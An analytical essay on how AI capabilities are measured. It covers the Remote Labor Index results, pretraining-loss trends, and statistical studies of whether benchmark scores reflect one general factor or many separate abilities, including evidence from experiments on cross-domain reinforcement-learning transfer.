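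It could easily have been longer, though. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that log-perplexity on OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Getting from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the earlier rate, but takes less than one at the later rate. A 2023 prediction that the rest would arrive soon therefore depended on an acceleration that had not yet happened.

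### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 complete projects, whereas most benchmarks use questions or short exercises. Freelancers had already done most of the projects for paying clients. The work includes architecture, product design, game development, video and data analysis. Each project comes with the client's brief, the necessary files and the finished product that a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and a few took more than 100 hours.

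An agent gets the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three people then each spend up to 20 minutes comparing it with the professional's, judging as a reasonable client would. They give it a 1 if the client would reject it, a 2 if it is as good as the professional's work, and a 3 if it is better. The majority decides, and the agent's score is the percentage of projects that earn a 2 or a 3. Judges agreed about 94 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish.

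In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5 percent, or about six projects, and earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991. GPT-5, which could pass for a person in a 15-minute conversation, scored 1.7 percent. Across all agents, judges marked 46 percent of the work as poor in quality and 36 percent as incomplete. One agent supplied eight seconds of video where the client had asked for eight minutes. Some submitted corrupt or empty files.

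Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's published results. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had scored 17.9 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 20.8 percent.

These percentages don't correspond directly to shares of jobs. The index leaves out physical work, tasks that require talking to the client or working in a team, and results that take months to judge, such as whether a website rises in search rankings. A system could score 100 percent and still be unable to tutor a student or manage a project. But a score of 41.3 percent means matching a specialist in each field, which no single freelancer could do across game design, architecture and audio.

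### Why fluency came first

People who accept these dates disagree about why the other abilities lagged. One answer is that the models were fluent but never fully understood language, so nobody has yet tested the claim that understanding language brings the rest. There was plenty of evidence of incomplete understanding in GPT-3's day, and some remained much later. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever described a model that fixes one bug by introducing a second, apologises, and then fixes the second by bringing back the first. He also said that a 15-year-old has learned from far less material and knows less, but would not make the mistakes AI systems make.

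This explanation is circular if every missing ability counts as proof of missing understanding. Testing it requires a measure of understanding that doesn't already include those abilities. With tools, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly answers 74 percent of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning in many disciplines, but it still fails most of the freelance projects. A person who could read and reason at that level but did badly on the projects would probably lack something other than comprehension.

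Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* disputes the stronger claim that a next-token predictor can't understand anything, whatever it does. It argues that prediction describes what a model's training rewards and leaves open what happens inside the model. It cites Anthropic's research on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude represents the relevant quantities as points along curves in six dimensions and compares them by rotating the curves, which is hard to dismiss as remembering which words go together.

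A second explanation is that text leaves out much of what people learn by looking, listening and handling things. Mazeika and colleagues found support for part of this. Many agents failed because they could not visually check their own work and correct it, especially in architecture, games and web design. One agent drew a house that looked different from one view to the next. Yet the few successes in 2025 included sound effects, logos and a recording from which an agent had separated the singer's voice. The agents could often produce pictures and sound, but were much worse at noticing what was wrong with them. Fable 5.2 reads charts much better than Fable 5.1 (73 percent against 45 on one test), which may have helped it with the projects, but it also improved at almost everything else in Anthropic's table.

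The evidence about tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words, is weaker. The language model that could not convince rock climbers failed at conversation, but that doesn't show it would be bad at planning a climb. Robots are a better test because they have to act on tacit knowledge rather than describe it.

A third explanation concerns what training rewards. Prediction rewards whatever is common in text, as the example with three models showed, and reinforcement learning rewards whatever a grader can score. In the same interview, Sutskever said that AI companies have teams that keep building new practice environments, often with published tests in mind. He compared the result to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins everything, but has a less successful career than a talented classmate who practised for 100 hours.

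The order in which abilities arrived fits this explanation best. A computer can check a proof or run a program thousands of times a day at little cost, while a person needs fifteen minutes to judge a floor plan. If abilities had arrived in order of how hard they are for people, agents would have mastered logos and slide shows long before the Navier–Stokes equations.

Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar pattern in its measures of progress. Capabilities began to improve faster at about the time developers turned to reasoning models, which are trained with more reinforcement learning and use more computing per answer. The exception was a coding test called WeirdML, where progress did not speed up. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not been training for those conditions. The jump on the Remote Labor Index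 is harder to explain by what developers trained for, because no program can grade its projects. Either training for checkable tasks carried over to those projects, or developers found a substitute for human judges.

The fourth explanation is that a model stops learning when its training ends, whereas a freelancer who works for one client for a year learns what that client likes. The index can't measure how much this matters, because every project in it is a first job for a new client.

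### Whether language unlocked the rest

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that one capability did unlock the rest. Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the many methods in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of text. Reinforcement learning on mathematics works because the model has already read mathematics. It has also read code, contracts and briefs for logos, so developers start each new task with a model that already has most of what it needs. On this view, the remaining step is proving short, and the rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in thirteen months is the last part of it.

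One language model now does all the work described above, except for the largest mathematical projects, which used many copies at once. By contrast, twenty years after Deep Blue, the best chess methods had spread to only two other board games, and each game needed its own network.

Sutskever's account supports the opposite view, that developers had to work for each advance separately. His main complaint was that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", so developers have to build skill again in each new area. In 2023 he told Patel that prediction would go "really, really far", though he doubted that it would be the final form of AGI. By 2025 he thought that text was running out, that making models a hundred times larger would not transform everything, and that progress would again depend on new ideas.

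A year later, prediction was improving faster than ever. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's figures as proof that pre-training had not reached its limit. But loss can fall because of new ideas as well as larger models, so the figures don't refute everything Sutskever said. They do count against the view that developers had got all they could from language and were adding the missing skills one at a time.

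The two verdicts differ on how much of each new ability came from the shared predictor rather than the additions. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates the split by comparing reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models equally good at predicting text, newer ones scored higher on an index of many benchmarks, and these scores rose about 52 percent as fast as those of the best downloadable reasoning models overall. The uncertainty range is 35 to 75 percent, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for the leading companies' private models. If it does, roughly half of recent progress came from better prediction, which helps with every task, and the other half from work done afterwards. That second half would count as separate work for each skill, in Sutskever's sense, only if each piece of work improved one skill and left the others alone.

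## How strongly language model scores rise and fall together

If some training improved only one skill, models with more of that training would score higher on tests of that skill and no higher on the rest. Researchers can check how often this happens by comparing many models' scores on many tests, using methods that psychologists developed for comparing people.

### The positive manifold

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little in common. The usual measure of this tendency is correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, 0 if they have no straight-line relation, and −1 if one falls in a straight line as the other rises. A set of tests has a positive manifold if every pair correlates positively.

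Spearman proposed general intelligence, or g, as the single source of the pattern. Krakauer (2026) explains in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists use the name for both a statistical summary of the scores and a mental capacity that would produce them. The summary is well established, but psychologists still argue about the capacity.

Principal component analysis is one way to compute the summary. Researchers first rescale the scores so that every test has the same spread. They then find the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation among models, which is called the first component. The second component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

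Here are made-up scores for six models on three tests:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Reading | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 13.3 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 20 | 16.7 |
| C | 30 | 40 | 30 | 33.3 |
| D | 40 | 30 | 40 | 36.7 |
| E | 50 | 50 | 60 | 53.3 |
| F | 60 | 60 | 50 | 56.7 |

The models rank in nearly the same order on every test, and scores on any two tests correlate at 0.89. Because the tests have the same spread and the same correlations with each other, the first principal component weights them equally, and a model's position on it depends only on its average score.

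Suppose we replace each model's scores with their average. Model A's average differs from its mathematics score by 6.7 points and from its other two scores by 3.3 each. The squares of all 18 differences add up to 400, while the squared distances of the 18 scores from the overall mean of 35 add up to 5,250. The averages therefore lose about 8 percent of the variance, and the first component accounts for the other 92 percent.

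There is a formula for this share when k tests all correlate with one another at r. If each test has a variance of 1, the total variance is k. The sum of the tests has a variance of k + k(k − 1)r, and scaling the weights so that their squares add up to 1 divides this by k. The first component's share of the total is then

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

If five tests all correlate with each other at 0.8, the first principal component accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.8) / 5, or 84 percent, of the variance in their standardized scores. The other four components account for 4 percent each.

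The first component's share of the variance means little unless we know how many tests were used. If the tests are completely unrelated, the share is 50 percent for two tests and 20 percent for five. The share comes close to the correlation between the tests only when there are many of them.

A large first component also describes differences among models, not how much any of them can do. If every model scored between 1 and 3 percent on a very hard test, those scores could still correlate perfectly with scores on all the other tests. Given the positive manifold, a model that does better than others on one test probably does better on another too, but it may do badly on both.

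### From three factors to one

Burnell, Hao and colleagues made an early attempt to apply this to language models in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). They compared the scores of 29 models, many of them versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They then used factor analysis, which is related to principal component analysis but models only the variation that the tasks share.

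Burnell and colleagues found three factors. Comprehension accounted for 33 percent of the variance, predicting text for 31 percent and reasoning for 17 percent. The factors overlapped, with comprehension correlating at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with prediction. The three-factor model fitted the data rather badly, as they had expected with so few models. However, a second method better suited to small samples also gave three factors.

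Differences in training explain at least part of this split. Some of the 29 models had extra training in following instructions, and these tended to score higher on the reasoning factor and lower on the prediction factor. A mixed group like this will show two factors where a group of uniformly trained models might show one.

A year later, Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* used a much larger sample. They downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-copies until 591 were left. Scores on every pair of the 12 tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73. The average correlation between mental tests in people is about 0.45 to 0.50.

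Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounted for about 66 percent of the variance in language model scores. In people, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50 percent. In addition to the general factor, Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower ones, for reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics, but they found only one weaker factor, which combined knowledge and reading.

The comparison with people makes the models' general factor look stronger than it is. Nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and none tested spatial ability, which any broad intelligence test for people includes. The three tests of knowledge correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were practically the same test. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that the narrow range of tests may have inflated their figure.

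The other reason is that models can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, so chance affects their scores less. Random error in test scores lowers the correlation between tests. When Ilić and Gignac used only their six shortest tests, the average correlation dropped to 0.63. That is still higher than in people, so test length is only part of the explanation.

### Larger and harder sets of tests

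Researchers have since tested stronger models on harder benchmarks and still find the general factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. They found a single factor, which explained 75 percent of the variance and was closely related to all ten benchmarks.

Epoch AI compared models' ranks on each benchmark rather than their raw scores, because scores bunch together when a benchmark is much too easy or too hard. Across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation between pairs was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. This gap is small, so a model's rank on a coding test predicts its rank on a mathematics test almost as well as its rank on another mathematics test would.

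Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2019 will score lower than one from 2025 on almost any test, so benchmarks that include both will agree closely. Some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham applied principal component analysis to benchmarks created since 2023, excluding models with fewer than eight scores. The first component explained about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. That share is lower than the rank correlations suggest, since the first component would explain about three-quarters of the variance in a large set of tests that all correlated at 0.73. Burnham's choice of benchmarks and models probably removed many of the weakest models, and therefore some of the variation in general ability.

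Burnham tested whether the smaller components meant anything by comparing them with components from random data of the same size, a check known as parallel analysis. The second component was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. Models scored high on the second component, which Burnham named "Claudiness", if they were good at using computers and other tools over many steps but poor at visual tasks and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

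We can mostly predict a model's benchmark scores from its general level of ability, and slightly better if we also know which company made it.

### One scale for models and benchmarks

Epoch AI turns this general level into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A plain average of scores would not work, because most models have been tested on only some of the benchmarks. A model tested only on hard benchmarks would have a lower average than a weaker model tested only on easy ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

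The index avoids this by estimating the difficulty of the benchmarks and the capability of the models together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. If C equals D, the expected score is 50 percent. Educational testers use the same kind of formula to compare students who sat different exams.

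Two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, can have very different slopes. WeirdML is a coding test and ARC-AGI consists of visual puzzles with abstract rules.

| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 174 | 91% | over 99% |

If a model scores 72 percent on ARC-AGI, the formula puts its capability at about 150 and predicts 59 percent on WeirdML, even if nobody has run it on that benchmark. In practice, Epoch AI estimates capability from all of a model's scores at once and requires at least four that are neither very high nor very low. Results from models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks, so a single scale can cover both old, easy tests and new, hard ones.

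The numbers are meaningful only relative to one another, because Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. By November 2026 the record was 174, set by Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The gap between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2 is 24 points, slightly more than the 20 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

The index's formula assumes that one number is enough to describe a model, so the index can't prove it. Better evidence comes from how closely the formula's predictions match the scores. Ho and colleagues found that the predictions accounted for an average of 81 percent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71 percent on those with more than 25.

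Ho and colleagues also compared the index with an outside measure, METR's time horizons. They found that the index accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of a model's time horizon. The median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 62 percent. Both capability and time horizons have risen steadily over the years, which would produce some agreement even between unrelated measures. But this is also true of the single benchmarks, and most of them accounted for less of the variation than the index did.

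The prediction errors vary by model family. Claude models did better than predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that requires locating places from pictures, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Similar differences remained in autumn 2026. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164 on a version that uses only software benchmarks.

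A three-point gap on the main index corresponds to about 6 percentage points on WeirdML and 16 on ARC-AGI for models that score near 50 percent. The overall ranking would have misled someone choosing a model to write software, though the gap is small compared with the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

### Whether reasoning models weakened the general factor

Krakauer asked whether the general factor had stayed equally strong as developers changed how they built models. Krakauer grouped 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 into four periods and ran a separate principal component analysis for each period, using four benchmarks: MMLU, school-level word problems, competition mathematics and short programming tasks.

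| Period | Models with all four scores | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The share falls from 92 to 64 percent as reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 arrive. Krakauer interprets this to mean that companies had been improving everything at once by making models larger, and that reasoning models then began to specialise. In the last period, a second component seems to separate models good at long chains of reasoning from those good at recalling a broad range of facts.

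But the last group holds only four models, which can differ in at most three independent ways. Even with random scores for four models on four benchmarks, the first component would explain about 60 percent of the variance on average. The 64 percent figure is therefore almost no evidence on whether the general factor had weakened. Krakauer also says that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. The earlier drop from 92 to 80 percent has slightly better support, but it is still based on small groups, of eight and then seven models.

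When Krakauer added the models one at a time in order of release and analysed all of them together, the share never fell below 90 percent. It peaked at 95.5 percent in early 2024 and ended at 93.3 percent, so the "fall" in the paper's title is about two percentage points in this analysis.

The pooled figure has the opposite problem, because it mixes weak early models with strong late ones. Krakauer corrected for this by subtracting the score expected from each model's release date. On five benchmarks and 19 models, the first component's share dropped from 90 to 77 percent, and every pair of benchmarks still correlated positively. Models that score higher than their release date predicts on one benchmark tend to do so on the others, so the general factor doesn't only reflect newer models beating older ones.

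Krakauer also removed the general factor and looked at what remained. Seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks then correlated negatively, with an average of −0.24, which Krakauer takes as evidence of hidden specialised abilities. Most of this result comes from the calculation itself. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights, so removing the general factor is much like subtracting each model's own average from its scores. The differences that remain for each model must add up to about zero, so a model that is above its average on one test must be below it on others. With five benchmarks, this makes the average correlation about −0.25 whatever abilities the models have.

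Scores on competition mathematics still correlated with scores on graduate-level science questions (0.59), as did scores on school word problems with those on short programming tasks (0.53). There may therefore be some narrower abilities below the general one, though this evidence is tentative because it comes from only 19 models.

### Why the counts of factors disagree

Researchers have reported one, two, three or more factors behind language model scores. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues found eight in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks (*IQ Test for LLMs*, 2025). These results conflict less than they seem to, because the number depends on the rule used to decide how many factors to keep.

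Maimon and colleagues arrived at eight factors by combining two rules. One keeps any factor that accounts for more variance than a single test does, and the other adds factors until they cover 85 percent of the total variance. Parallel analysis is stricter because it keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance than one from random data would. Random scores for 60 models on 44 tasks would produce components that account for up to 3.4 times as much variance as a single test, so some of the eight factors may be noise. Haznitrama and colleagues used parallel analysis and found one factor.

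A dominant factor can also coexist with smaller real ones. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70 percent of the variance, but as many as three components exceed what random data would produce. Researchers could therefore correctly describe these data as having either one general factor or three factors.

Missing scores make the counting harder, because principal component analysis needs a complete table and nobody has one. Burnham filled each gap using the five most similar models, which probably strengthens whatever pattern the table already has. Krakauer left out models with missing scores, which reduced the five-benchmark analysis from 39 models to 19. The gaps are also not random, since developers can choose which scores to publish.

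The choice of models matters at least as much. In the table of six made-up models, every pair of tests correlates at 0.89. But for the two best models alone, reading correlates at −1 with the other tests, because F beats E at mathematics and coding but loses at reading. Leaving out the other four models removes the large differences in general level, so only the small differences between the tests remain.

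Scores rise and fall together less closely among the strongest language models than across models of every size. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) measures this with "effective dimensions", a number that equals 1 if one component accounts for all the variance and equals the number of tests if the components share the variance evenly. For example, five tests that all correlate at 0.8 have 1.4 effective dimensions. Across models of every size, one general factor dominates, so one number is enough to describe how a small model differs from a large one. Among the strongest models alone, there are between 2.9 and 4.8 effective dimensions, depending on the set of benchmarks, so comparing them takes several numbers.

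For this reason, *BenchScope* (2026) treats the number of effective dimensions as a property of both the benchmark and the group of models tested, not as a count of separate abilities, and recommends recalculating it as models change. One popular software benchmark has about eight effective dimensions for the 134 agents in that analysis, although all its tasks involve fixing code.

Large samples can be misleading too, because public leaderboards contain many slightly altered copies of the same few models. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures for the scores of more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. They preferred one with a general factor plus a smaller separate factor for each benchmark. The general factor rose reliably with model size. Training in following instructions went with much better scores on the part of the instruction-following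 benchmark that was independent of the general factor, but with worse scores on the corresponding part of a benchmark that requires reasoning through long stories. Some training therefore improves one skill without improving the rest, even among models whose scores mostly rise and fall together.

Saturated benchmarks hide such differences. Under the ECI formula, a model with a capability of 166 should score about 99 percent on ARC-AGI, and one with 174 should score only about 1 point more. Mistakes in the questions can easily change scores by more than that. Scores on the benchmark then stop correlating with scores on harder tests, even if the ability behind them still does. A test that every model fails has the same problem.

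Narrow sets of tests cause the opposite error, by making abilities look more alike than they are. The ADeLe Team, a group that rates tasks by how much they demand of 18 separate abilities, objects that Burnham used mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. Haznitrama and colleagues found that scores on picture puzzles, in which the model picks the shape missing from a grid, had almost no correlation (0.09) with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. They compared at most ten models, so the true correlation could be considerably higher, but adding more tests of this kind could well reveal another factor.

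The ADeLe Team's other objection matters more for forecasts. Factor analysis can only find abilities that some models have more of than others. If nearly all models have an ability, or nearly all lack it, it causes no differences in their scores and so never appears as a factor. Suppose no model could learn a job over several months the way a new employee does. A study of those models could still find one factor that explains 95 percent of the variance, and it would not show that this ability was missing.

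## Whether the general factor is one ability or many improved at once

A general factor can also summarise scores accurately without causing them. Prices tend to rise together, so economists can describe them with one index, but a subsidy that makes bread cheaper won't bring down rents. The factor supports the claim that one capability unlocks the rest only if it is an ability that models use in all the tasks. Solving the chosen problem must also raise that ability, not just the score on that problem, and the tasks that models still fail must depend on it too.

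### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI's Greg Burnham describes two worlds that would produce a general factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes unrelated work to improve. Developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things.

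Progress in AI has looked narrow at some times and broad at others. DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Later, models trained only to predict web text overtook specialised programs on one language task after another.

Benchmark scores look much the same whether one general ability improved or several separate abilities improved at once. If a company's new model beats its old one at mathematics, coding and reading, one shared ability may have improved, or three teams may have each improved one of the skills separately.

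### Spearman and Thomson

Psychologists have had the same argument about people for more than a century. Spearman thought the general factor came from a single source, a kind of "mental energy". In 1916 Godfrey Thomson argued that people's scores on different tests could rise and fall together without a single source, if each test draws on many small abilities and the tests share some of them.

Suppose there are 100 small abilities, all unrelated and equally important, and each test uses 60 of them picked at random. Two tests then share 36 abilities on average, and their scores correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. For ten such tests, the first principal component would account for about 64 percent of the variance, close to what Ilić and Gignac found for language models. Yet on average, fewer than one of the 100 abilities would be used in all ten tests.

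The two theories predict different results from training. If training raises Spearman's single ability, scores rise on every test. If training improves ten of Thomson's small abilities that one test uses, another test will use about six of them, so scores on it will rise about 60 percent as much. Performance on a task that depends entirely on an ability outside those ten will not improve.

Krakauer applies the dispute to language models. If their scores rise together because the models share a design and a training objective, the general factor is closer to a real mechanism. It is closer to a statistical summary if the scores rise together because the models learned from much of the same text, or because later models are better at everything.

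Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that a system can be good at many things without a single "intelligence" behind them. They imagine engineers building a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer aims for good results in all three. Another assumes that an "athletic intelligence" underlies them and tries to build that. The first engineer can succeed whether or not athletic intelligence exists, so a robot that plays all three sports well doesn't prove its existence. Dhar and colleagues add that no such quality could meet the sports' conflicting demands, but they stipulate this in their example and don't show that it holds for language models.

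### How release dates can create a general factor

Comparing old models with new ones can make even unrelated abilities correlate. In the made-up scores below, translation and reading floor plans are unrelated, but developers improved both between 2024 and 2026.

| Release year | Model | Translation | Floor plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A | 20 | 20 |
| 2024 | B | 20 | 40 |
| 2024 | C | 40 | 20 |
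| 2024 | D | 40 | 40 |
| 2026 | E | 60 | 60 |
| 2026 | F | 60 | 80 |
| 2026 | G | 80 | 60 |
| 2026 | H | 80 | 80 |

The average score on each test is 30 in 2024 and 70 in 2026, so the shared trend contributes a variance of 20², or 400. Within each year, scores differ from the average by 10, which adds a variance of 100. The correlation between any two tests across all eight models is the trend's share of the total variance, 400/500, or 0.8. Among the four models from either year, the correlation is zero, because a model that is good at translation is no more likely than the others to be good at floor plans. Five unrelated abilities with the same trend would produce a first component that accounts for 84 percent of the variance.

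Real scores differ somewhat from this, since Krakauer's benchmarks still correlated after the correction for release date. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, made a similar correction to July 2026 scores for 96 model configurations, counting each reasoning setting of a model separately, on 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work. Release date accounted for about half the variation in the first factor. Removing the effect of date cut that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, though the uncertainty range for the change runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. With only one entry per model, the drop was 24 points. Parallel analysis still found one factor after the correction in the main analysis.

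The shared trend therefore inflates the general factor but doesn't explain all of it. However, correcting for the trend can't distinguish the deep world from the contingent one. As Zhu points out, the trend includes real progress. If a single ability had improved steadily and every company had the same amount of it at any given time, subtracting the trend would remove all sign of it. Conversely, in the contingent world, a company with more money, staff and computing power would lead on many unrelated abilities at once, even among models released in the same month.

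### Separating size from ability

Model size is another possible source of the general factor. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, Kearns (2025) examined 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of questions, which ranged from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. In an ordinary factor analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72 percent of the common variance, and larger models tended to score higher on it. Kearns concluded that this factor was mostly a proxy for model size.

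Kearns then built a "structured capabilities model" to separate the two. In ordinary factor analysis, each score is a weighted sum of hidden abilities plus an error. Kearns's version lets a language model's size, measured by the logarithm of its number of adjustable values, influence each ability. It also replaces the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve that starts at the score expected from guessing. With these changes, one factor no longer dominates, and the three largest account for 41, 36 and 14 percent of the common variance.

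These three factors improve at different model sizes. The one most closely tied to counting and simple formulas starts to improve in fairly small models, while the one tied to following objects through a series of swaps appears mostly in the largest.

But the split came mostly from the S-shaped curve, not from size. When Kearns used the curve and left size out, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 37 and 14 percent, almost exactly the same as with size included. The result therefore doesn't show that the dominant factor only reflected size. Separately, Kearns subtracted the score expected from each model's size, and the average correlation between question sets fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Models that do better than their size predicts on one set therefore still tend to do better on others. The structured model also predicted scores on left-out question sets somewhat better than an older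 method did, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Even if the general factor tracked model size perfectly, that wouldn't show whether it is one ability or many. A larger model might have more of one ability, or it might have room for more separate ones. Making models larger improves many skills at once, but that doesn't mean that improving one skill improves the others.

### Training one skill and testing the others

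Researchers can test this directly by training a model on one subject and measuring how its other skills change. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of one model on the same mathematics problems in two ways. The copy trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, improved from 29.7 to 40.6 percent on coding and from 42.6 to 57.7 percent on graduate-level science questions. The copy trained to imitate a larger model's worked solutions improved almost as much at science, but its coding score fell to 21.9 percent and its instruction-following score fell from 69 to 42. So the effect on other skills depends on the training method as well as the subject.

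In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared reinforcement learning on mathematics with reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests. They trained each version of a small model on 5,000 prompts. For chat, a second program scored the answers by predicting which ones people would prefer.

| Training | Mathematics | Coding | Open-ended conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
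| Mathematics problems | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Chat requests | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training on mathematics raised the coding score by 24 points but the mathematics score by only 8, and training on chat did almost as much for both. Either kind of training probably helped the model use abilities it already had from reading a great deal of mathematics and code, since 5,000 chat requests are unlikely to have taught it to program. The gain in coding is therefore weaker evidence for the deep world than it first appears. Yin and colleagues found that most of the gain in mathematics came from fewer reasoning errors, not from tidier answers. Conversation improved much less without training on chat.

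Other experiments fit this explanation. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model's mathematics score rose by about 20 points whichever of four subjects it trained on, while its logic and puzzle scores rose mainly when it trained on those subjects. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that mathematics, coding and science benefited from training on other subjects, while logic, simulation and questions about tables gained little. Both papers suggest that the original training text contained more of the subjects that benefited. If so, training on one subject mostly improves other skills that a model already partly has, and helps least with the missing skills that a forecaster wants to know about.

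Training on one subject sometimes makes a model worse at others. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics helped with puzzles but often hurt coding, the opposite of what Yin and colleagues saw. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) describes a coding model that got 30 percent better at coding and 23 percent worse elsewhere. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training on mathematics made some models better at applying specialist knowledge but made all of them worse at carrying out set procedures. Nearly all these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and the results vary with the starting model and the details of training.

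Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) got more encouraging results with a much larger model. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, they trained an open model with about a trillion parameters on 1,700 coding tasks, and its scores rose on all six coding benchmarks they tried. On one that has agents spend hours building complete systems, it went from 1 success in 20 to 5 in 20. All three work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks, so they had a stake in the result.

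Mehta and colleagues compared the model's work before and after training, and the comparison suggests why the gains carried over. The original model usually came close, and on one benchmark its typical failed attempt passed 86 percent of the tests for the new feature. It would miss a requirement, test only the cases its own code could handle, or break something that already worked. The trained model avoided these mistakes on the tasks it newly solved. Mehta and colleagues conclude that it had mostly learned how to finish a job, since it already had most of the knowledge it needed. They also cite earlier work in which training on office tasks, with no programming, raised a score on a software benchmark from 20.5 to 26.3 percent.

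Checking one's work is the sort of ability Thomson had in mind, because many tasks use it but none consists of it alone. Partial overlap between tasks explains the experiments better than a single ability or a set of wholly separate ones. With partial overlap, improving at one task can bring large gains on related tasks, small gains on distant ones, and none where something other than the shared abilities limited the model.

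### Specialised training and unusual tests

Developers' spending is weaker evidence. Burnham notes that developers are investing heavily in practice environments for particular industries. In a fully deep world, they could save that money by training models on whatever tasks were cheapest to grade. But they might also buy such environments if skills carried over well. If practice on coding brought 60 percent of the possible improvement in accounting, it might still be worth paying to improve an accounting product further.

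Burnham sees slight support for the contingent world in the "Claudiness" component, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics, where it had not made a similar effort.

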